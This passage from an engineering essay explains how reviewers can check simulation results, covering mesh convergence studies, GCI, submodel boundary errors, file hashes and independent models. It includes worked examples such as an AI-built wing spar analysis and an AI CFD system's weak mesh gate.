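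The momentum balance is also less independent than it looks. In the pipe with too little friction, the pressure drop is 26 Pa per metre and the wall friction 0.65 Pa. Over one metre of pipe:

- force from the pressure drop = 26 × 0.00785 = 0.20 N
- friction force on the wall = 0.65 × 0.314 = 0.20 N

The forces balance, although both should be 0.71 N according to the handbook friction factor.

Mechanical energy is more useful for flows that hardly compress. The solver does not balance it directly, so it may not add up. The total-pressure loss multiplied by the volume flow rate should equal the power that viscosity and the turbulence model remove, summed over all the cells. In the pipe with the correct loss, this is 90 Pa per metre × 0.00785 m³/s, or 0.71 W per metre. If the cells add up to only 0.5 W per metre, false mixing on a coarse mesh probably removes the other 0.2 W per metre. The sum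 requires a short script and a mesh that resolves the flow next to the wall, since a wall function hides much of the dissipation in the first cell. The check does not show whether the turbulence model removes the right amount of power.

### How far the files can be trusted

All of these checks assume that the files are complete and unaltered. Plots are the easiest part to change, even by accident. If the colour scale ends at 250 MPa, a region at 300 MPa can appear the same red as one at 250 MPa. Averaging, the viewing angle or hiding part of the model can also conceal a peak.

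A reviewer who redraws the plot from the raw output controls all of these settings. Redrawing takes perhaps ten minutes and shows whether the original picture represents the output fairly. It does not show that the mesh was good enough, and it works only if the analyst saved the right data. Many programs store only averaged stresses or the last step unless the user asks for more.

A reviewer can also check a stress value against the displacements in the same file. At the edge of a hole in a thin elastic plate, the only stress runs along the edge, so it equals the elastic modulus times the strain along the edge. Suppose two neighbouring nodes on the edge of a hole in a steel plate start 0.5 mm apart and the load moves them 0.00075 mm further apart. The strain is 0.0015, and with a modulus of 200 GPa the stress is 300 MPa. If the file gives 240 MPa at that point, stress recovery has lost a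 fifth of the peak or someone has edited the number. The check requires displacements printed to enough digits, and those displacements still include the mesh's discretization error.

A solver log records the solver version, warnings, element count and usually the finish time. A reviewer can compare the element count with the mesh and the total mass with the volume on the drawing. If they agree, the analyst is unlikely to have mixed up files from two runs. Agreement is weaker evidence against deliberate changes, because a log is normally a plain text file that anyone can edit. A run's log also does not cover earlier runs in other folders.

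A file hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. It can reveal later changes to the file, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. If someone other than the analyst recorded the hash on the day of the run, a match shows that the file has not changed since then. If the analyst calculated it on the day of submission, a match shows only that the file has not changed since submission. A hash cannot show whether the analysis is good or how it was selected, since an analyst who runs twelve cases and submits the most favourable can provide a valid hash for it.

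Hashes are more useful if the analyst sends them to the reviewer before the run. If the analyst sends the hash of the mesh and input file, along with the place where the stress or loss will be read, before starting the solver, the reviewer can detect any later change of mesh or reading point. The analyst could still have tried several meshes beforehand, so the reviewer also needs a record of those runs. One way to protect this record is to include in each entry the hash of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. An analyst who controls the whole record could still rebuild it, unless the team regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside.

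A repeated run often produces output with a different hash even if nobody has changed anything. Processors that share a calculation may add numbers in a different order, which alters the last digits. When the hashes differ, the reviewer should compare the values themselves.

Omitted runs are the hardest problem to detect from the submitted files alone. The best evidence is usually in outside records that the analyst does not control. Commercial solvers often request a licence from a central server each time they start, and the server logs the request. If the log shows 14 starts in the week of the analysis and the submission lists three runs, the reviewer can ask about the other 11. Most of them may have been crashes or typing errors, so the count alone is not enough to accuse the analyst of hiding results. Free software such as OpenFOAM has no licence server, and the nearest equivalent is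 the job record of a shared computer.

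## Checks that need a new calculation

A reviewer who still doubts a number after checking the files can recalculate it. The table lists the usual ways to do this, from least to most work. The setup times are rough estimates.

| Check | Cost | Fault it finds | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook formula | Minutes by hand | A peak stress or friction far too low | Errors of a few per cent |
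| Submodel of one fillet or hole | An hour or two of setup, often a short run | A mesh too coarse at that spot | Errors in the model of the whole part |
| One refined run | 8 times the cells if every element is halved | A result that depends on the mesh | The size of the error, unless the convergence rate is known |
| Three-mesh study | 14% more cells by coarsening twice, 72 times as many by refining twice | The size of the discretization error | Wrong loads, supports or turbulence model |
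| Independent model in another program | Days of an engineer's time | Wrong inputs and software faults | Assumptions that both models share |

The handbook formula should come first, because a reported stress well below it already justifies a finer mesh.

### Eight times the cells

Halving the element length in all three directions replaces each element with eight, and computing time rises at least eightfold. An unsteady flow usually needs half the time step as well, so the run takes about 16 times as long. For a large solid part, a stress program that solves its equations directly instead of by iteration can take about 64 times as long.

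By the same arithmetic, coarsening takes little extra computation, since two more runs with elements twice and four times as long add only 1/8 + 1/64 of the original cells, or 14%. According to *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022), the easiest way to create a family of meshes is to start from a very dense one and thin it out. Coarsening works only if the coarser meshes still capture the feature. The L-shaped bracket's elements already average 6 to 7 mm in length, and its fillet has an 8 mm arc, so coarser runs would be useless for that part.

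Rerunning a case on one finer mesh shows whether the answer changes, but a large change can have a cause other than discretization error. *AeroZoo* (2026), a collection of simulated flows for training AI models, reran nine of its cases on finer meshes. The result for a sphere changed by 19%. The original run had never reached a stable average, while the run on the finer mesh settled into a steady flow. When two meshes produce different kinds of flow, the difference between their results can't be used to estimate the error.

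### Submodels and the errors they inherit

A submodel is a separate, fine-mesh model of the region around one feature. If a reviewer wants elements a quarter as long at the bracket's fillet, refining the whole part would take 790 × 64, or about 51,000 elements. A submodel would need only about 2,500 if the region around the fillet is 5% of the volume. NAFEMS also accepts refining just that region inside the full model, because local stresses have little effect far away. This takes more computing than a submodel, but it lets the rest of the part respond to the better mesh.

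To build a submodel, the analyst first solves the whole part on a coarse mesh, then cuts out a region and prescribes how the cut faces move. The rest of the part therefore cannot respond to changes in the submodel. *Node-based submodeling*, a software manual page, describes the most common method, in which the program interpolates the movements of the cut faces from the coarse solution. If these movements are wrong, refining the submodel's mesh makes the solution converge to the wrong stress.

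A plate pulled equally in all directions by a stress S shows how large this error can be. With a hole of radius a, the exact stress along the edge of the hole is 2S. Take the extreme case in which the coarse mesh misses the hole completely. The analyst then cuts out a ring of outer radius b around the hole and gives its outer edge the movements of a plate without one. With ν for Poisson's ratio, elasticity theory gives

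peak = 2S / [1 + ((1 + ν)/(1 − ν)) × a²/b²]

If the analyst prescribes the stress S on the outer edge instead of the movement, the result is

peak = 2S / (1 − a²/b²)

For ν = 0.3 the errors are:

| Outer radius of the submodel | Error with prescribed movement | Error with prescribed stress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | −32% | +33% |
| 3a | −17% | +13% |
| 5a | −7% | +4% |
| 10a | −2% | +1% |

Because the hole makes the plate more flexible, a boundary that moves as if there were no hole restrains the ring too much. Prescribing stress at the boundary instead restrains it too little, so in this plate the true peak lies between the two results. Running both calculations takes little extra time and shows whether the cut is too close to the hole, although in other parts the true peak may not lie between them.

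Tests on a more ordinary part showed an error in the same direction and of roughly the same size. In *Effect of Boundary Conditions on Finite Element Submodeling*, Sracic and Elke (2018) analysed a cantilever with a hole. Submodels cut very close to the hole gave peak stresses up to 20% too low. The error fell when they cut farther from the hole or used a finer mesh in the first model. COMSOL's *Submodeling Analysis of a Shaft* advises cutting where the stress is fairly smooth.

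A reviewer can enlarge the submodel region and see whether the peak stress changes. *Verification of Submodeling for the Finite Element Analysis of Stress Concentrations* presents a systematic version of this check. On four two-dimensional test problems, the check always correctly showed whether the submodel's boundary conditions were accurate enough, and when they were not, enlarging the region always corrected them.

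### From three meshes to an error estimate

Richardson extrapolation estimates the exact answer from the way results change between meshes. It assumes that the meshes are fine enough for the error to shrink as a power of the element size h:

f(h) = f₀ + C hᵖ

Here f₀ is the answer on an infinitely fine mesh, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the results on the fine, medium and coarse meshes, with a refinement ratio of r between neighbours. Subtracting removes f₀:

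- f₂ − f₁ = C hᵖ (rᵖ − 1)
- f₃ − f₂ = C hᵖ rᵖ (rᵖ − 1)

Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives rᵖ, and therefore the order:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

The error left on the fine mesh is C hᵖ, so

remaining error = (f₂ − f₁)/(rᵖ − 1)

Patrick Roache's grid convergence index (GCI) turns this error into a cautious percentage by adding a safety factor F:

GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / |f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

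The usual safety factor, F, is 1.25 with three meshes and 3 with two, where the analyst has to assume the order of convergence, p. The value 1.25 is empirical and based on hundreds of flow calculations, according to *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft*. Roache introduced the index in *Perspective* to relate any refinement test to the result expected from halving the element size with a second-order method. With F = 3, a refinement ratio r = 2 and p = 2, the index equals the percentage change between the two solutions.

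*On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (2021) emphasises that the index gives a range centred on the fine-mesh result, not on the extrapolated value.

The plate with a round hole can serve as a test because its exact peak stress is known. At a load of 100 MPa, elements of 0.2a, 0.1a and 0.05a give 243.8, 268.8 and 283.5 MPa at the centre of the first element. The stress rises by 25.0 MPa and then 14.7 MPa, so rᵖ = 1.70 and p = 0.76. The estimated remaining error is about 21 MPa, which gives an extrapolated peak of about 305 MPa, compared with the true 300 MPa. The GCI is 9.3%, which gives a range of 257 to 310 MPa that contains the true value.

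An analyst who runs only the two finer meshes and assumes second-order convergence would estimate a remaining error of 4.9 MPa. With the factor of 1.25, the top of the range is 289.6 MPa, so the plate would pass a 290 MPa limit that it would fail using the three-mesh estimate.

An observed order that is too high has the same effect. *XRePIT* (2025), which combines machine learning with OpenFOAM, reports an order of 5.34 for the heat transfer at a hot wall. The result rose from 45.976 to 55.366 and then 57.497 as the mesh became finer. The fine mesh has about 2.5 times as many cells as the medium one, so r is about 1.35. The GCI of the fine mesh is 1.2% with the reported order, but 5.6% with second order, which is typical of such programs. A reviewer should not accept an observed order well above the one the numerical method is designed to have, because the coarse mesh is probably too coarse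 for the formula.

The formula also fails if the steps grow, as they do at a singularity, or if they change sign. In *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026), the result changed more between the medium and fine meshes than between the coarse and medium ones, so the paper treats the index only as a rough guide to mesh sensitivity. The paper also makes the cautious assumption of first-order convergence, because concentrations change steeply near the walls.

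### What a small refinement step hides

Two nearly identical meshes give nearly identical answers, even if both answers are wrong. The term rᵖ − 1 corrects for this. The table shows how much error a 1% change leaves on the finer mesh:

| Refinement ratio | Growth in cells, three dimensions | Error left, second order | Error left, first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 2.2 times | 1.4% | 3.3% |
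| 1.1 | 1.33 times | 4.8% | 10% |
| 1.05 | 1.16 times | 9.8% | 20% |

If a submission reports that adding a third more cells changed the stress by only 1%, the row for 1.1 applies. NAFEMS's rule that two meshes with the same result must have converged therefore holds only if their element sizes differ substantially where the analyst reads the result.

A common minimum for the refinement ratio between meshes is 1.3, though a NASA tutorial accepts 1.1. According to Volupe's *Grid Convergence Index (GCI) calculator*, the 1.3 figure is based on experience rather than a derivation. Small ratios also magnify noise, because stopping a run before it converges can change the result as much as changing the mesh does. *Pressure demand and solute replacement in a collagen-plugged bioreactor* (2026) uses a ratio of 1.185 between its two finest meshes and therefore calls its GCI of below 0.3% only indicative.

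AI CFD Scientist, the research system that Somasekharan and colleagues built, applies a much weaker test. Its mesh gate compares the baseline mesh with one refined by about 10% near walls and 5% elsewhere. If a quantity of interest changes by more than 5%, the system flags it for Richardson extrapolation or a GCI. In an example paper that the system wrote about flow over a row of hills, it applied these percentages to the number of cells in each block of the mesh, which raised the number of mesh points from 61,000 to 69,956. In a two-dimensional flow, this is an average refinement ratio of √(69,956/61,000), or 1.07.

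The largest change was 2.47%, in the peak wall friction, and the system accepted the baseline mesh. That change implies an error of about 17% on the refined mesh if the friction converges at second order, and about 35% if it converges at first order. Even at second order, a change just under the 5% threshold could imply an error of about a third.

The error in that flow could be much smaller than these figures, which are only a warning about the gate. The average wall friction rose by 1.0% between the coarse and baseline meshes and then fell by 0.5%, so it has no order of convergence. Halving the cell size would have been far more informative. In two dimensions that takes only four times as many cells, and the baseline mesh had fewer than 45,000.

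### Convergence checks on known peak stresses

Convergence checks can be tested on problems whose exact peak stress is known. Sinclair, Beisheim and Roache used seven such problems in *Effective Convergence Checks for Verifying Finite Element Stresses at Two-Dimensional Stress Concentrations*. They classed errors as satisfactory (1 to 5%), good (0.2 to 1%) or excellent (below 0.2%), then compared the level their checks assigned with the level of the true error. Beisheim and colleagues repeated the test on twelve three-dimensional problems.

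| | Problems | Assessments | Correct level | One level too cautious | Too optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 7 | 91 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Three dimensions | 12 | 111 | 99 | 12 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that a well-designed mesh study can catch a peak stress that is too low. But the 202 assessments cover only 19 problems, and assessments of the same problem are not independent. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the checks could still be too optimistic for as many as 15% of parts. The levels are also broad, since errors of 1.1% and 4.9% both count as satisfactory.

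Sinclair and Kardak construct what they call a tuned test problem for a part that no handbook covers. It has the same overall shape as the part, a slightly higher peak stress and an exact solution. A reviewer can mesh it the same way as the submitted part and measure the error directly.

### A wing spar that did not get its pass

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) applied a convergence rule to a 2.4 m aluminium wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generated the geometry, which passed 23 automatic checks. Conventional software created three meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements and ran the stress analysis on each.

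Before the run, Tan fixed the largest acceptable change between the medium and fine meshes: 1% for deflection and buckling load, and 5% for stress. The change is a percentage of the fine-mesh value. Tan also expected a stress peak at the clamped root, and defined a zone there to exclude from the flange stress. The results at the highest positive load were:

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Converged |
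|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | Yes |
| Flange stress outside the excluded zone | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | No |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | No |

The flange stress was 53% of the 469 MPa yield stress, so a rule based on the size of the stress alone would have passed the spar. Under Tan's rule, the stress result was "not converged", so the question went to an engineer. The spar passed on buckling because the buckling load had converged and was more than three times the required value.

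The available evidence justified withholding the pass. The flange stress had risen to 35% above its medium-mesh value, and if it kept rising by the same factor, it would exceed the yield stress after three more refinements. The excluded peak at the root rose from 255.1 to 299.3 and then to 340.2 MPa. These increases shrink so slowly that Richardson extrapolation gives a peak of about 850 MPa. That figure is worthless as a prediction, because a change of a few megapascals on any mesh would alter it greatly, but it shows that the peak is far from converged.

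The spar may still be sound. The high flange stress had moved to the tip, where a rigid connection applies the load, and Tan's rule did not account for a peak there. After recording the verdicts, Tan checked the flange again, excluding 0.2 m at each end. The stress in the remaining length changed by only 0.2%, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, and beam theory gives 171.3 MPa at the root. The stiffener remained unresolved, with a change of about 13% even when Tan left out the elements nearest the flanges.

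An analyst who could redraw the excluded zone after seeing the results could have reported the 0.2% and claimed convergence for the flange. Tan instead recorded the gap in the rule and left any correction to a future run. But Tan wrote the rule, ran the study and judged the outcome, so this one case cannot show how well such a rule would restrain an analyst who needed the study to pass.

### Who chooses the region and the tolerance

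The wing spar and AI CFD Scientist used the same 5% tolerance, but it meant very different things. Tan's elements became about half as long between the medium and fine meshes, so a 5% change would leave an error of about 1.7% at second order, compared with about a third in the hill flow. A reviewer who wants to limit the remaining error to E should accept a change of at most

E × (rᵖ − 1)

To keep the error within 5% under first-order convergence, the result can change by at most 5% between meshes if the element size is halved, but by only 0.5% if the element size is reduced by a factor of 1.1. A designer who chooses both the refinement ratio and the tolerance can make almost any mesh pass.

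Where a mesh is refined and checked matters as much as how many elements it has. A designer can double the element count in the thick, lightly loaded part of a bracket, leave the fillet alone and report that the peak stress did not change. A poor choice of location can also be innocent. *Assessment of Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Modeling of Jet Interaction* (2026) judges its mesh by the air speed at one representative point downstream of a group of fans. The speed there converges quickly, at about third order, but this is little evidence of how good the mesh is elsewhere in the flow.

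The reviewer should publish the tolerance before the designer starts, but name the region to be refined only after the designer has submitted the mesh. Knowing the tolerance early lets designers plan for it, but if they also knew which fillet the reviewer would refine, they could mesh that one well and neglect the rest. On a part with many similar features, the reviewer can refine the most highly stressed one and another chosen at random.

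Designers can reasonably object that they know the part better, and that a careless or hostile reviewer could demand convergence at a sharp corner where the result will not converge on any mesh. The designer should therefore be able to challenge the reviewer's choice in writing before the new run starts, and propose another way to assess the corner. The reviewer also should not move the region or tighten the tolerance after seeing the result.

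### Error bounds without trusting the solver

A mesh study estimates the error, but for some problems a reviewer can obtain a guaranteed limit. Twisting a square bar of side a is a simple example. Its resistance to twisting is proportional to a number J, which is 0.1406a⁴. Two rough assumptions enclose it:

- The cross-section stays flat. This prevents movements that the real bar would make, so the bar is too stiff, and J = a⁴/6 = 0.167a⁴.
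- The stress follows a simple formula that balances the torque and leaves the sides of the bar free. This stress pattern stores more energy than the real one, so the bar is too flexible, and J = 5a⁴/36 = 0.139a⁴.

The true value has to lie between the two, and a reader can confirm this without running a solver or knowing the exact answer.

William Prager and John Synge proved the general result for elastic parts in 1947. A standard finite element solution has movements that fit together, but its stresses do not balance the load exactly at every point. An equilibrated stress field does balance it, inside each element, across every boundary between elements and at every free surface. If the size of a stress difference is measured by its strain energy, then

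(computed − true)² + (equilibrated − true)² = (computed − equilibrated)²

Anyone can calculate the right-hand side from the two fields, and the error in the computed stress cannot exceed that value. The reviewer needs only a short program to check that the movements fit together and respect the supports, check that the other field balances the load, and calculate the size of the difference. The check works regardless of who produced the fields or what software they used.

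The limit applies to the energy of the whole part, which is a poor guide to the peak stress. In the twisted bar, the flat cross-section gives a peak of 4.24T/a³, where T is the torque, and the equilibrated field gives 4.50T/a³. Both are below the true peak of 4.81T/a³. Engineers can bound the average stress over a small patch by solving a second problem with a load on that patch, but the bounds generally widen as the patch shrinks. At a single point, the second problem has infinite energy, so the standard method gives no bound.

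Turbulent flow is harder still because the proof depends on an energy principle for linear elastic parts. The time-averaged flow equations have no equivalent principle, and they can have more than one solution. Even a perfect bound on the discretization error would not include the turbulence model's error, which was the larger problem in the diffuser.

*Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026) compares guaranteed intervals with the GCI for a medical electrode. The guaranteed interval was wide on a mesh that was inadequate near the electrode's edge, but it contained the reference value. On good meshes, the GCI gave narrower ranges for local quantities, but those ranges were not guaranteed. Electric fields are simpler than stress, so these results may not carry over to brackets.

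The paper also tests two models with deliberate faults. The correct electrical resistance was 93.95 ohms. A model with two materials' conductivities swapped gave 136.8 ohms, and one with a missing geometric factor gave 0.393 ohms. Both converged cleanly, with narrow GCI ranges around the wrong values. A guaranteed bound would also use the swapped conductivities if the checking program read them from the submitted file, so the reviewer should enter the values from the brief.

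### An independent model in another program

A second model can expose swapped materials or a wrong support, but only if the second analyst builds it from the drawing and the brief, because the original input file would carry over its mistakes. The second model must also cover the suspect details, which the peer review of the Florida bridge did not do.

Agreement between two programs on the same mesh is weak evidence that the mesh is adequate. In the bioreactor study, two solvers gave 2.95 and 2.94 for the ratio of two flushing times. When the researchers split every cell into four, the lag that this ratio measures increased slightly. The solvers agreed closely because they used the same mesh and so shared much of its discretization error. Programs can also share an error from their physical model. Three commercial programs with the same turbulence model all missed the separation in the diffuser.

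Two AI agents may share mistakes too. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies. A second agent from another company is therefore a weaker check than it seems. It helps more to give the second agent a different method, such as quadratic elements instead of linear ones, or a hand calculation of the support forces. If the two agents' results disagree, the reviewer should compare the total load, then the support forces, then the deflection, and finally the peak stress, because the first of these to differ usually shows where the fault is.
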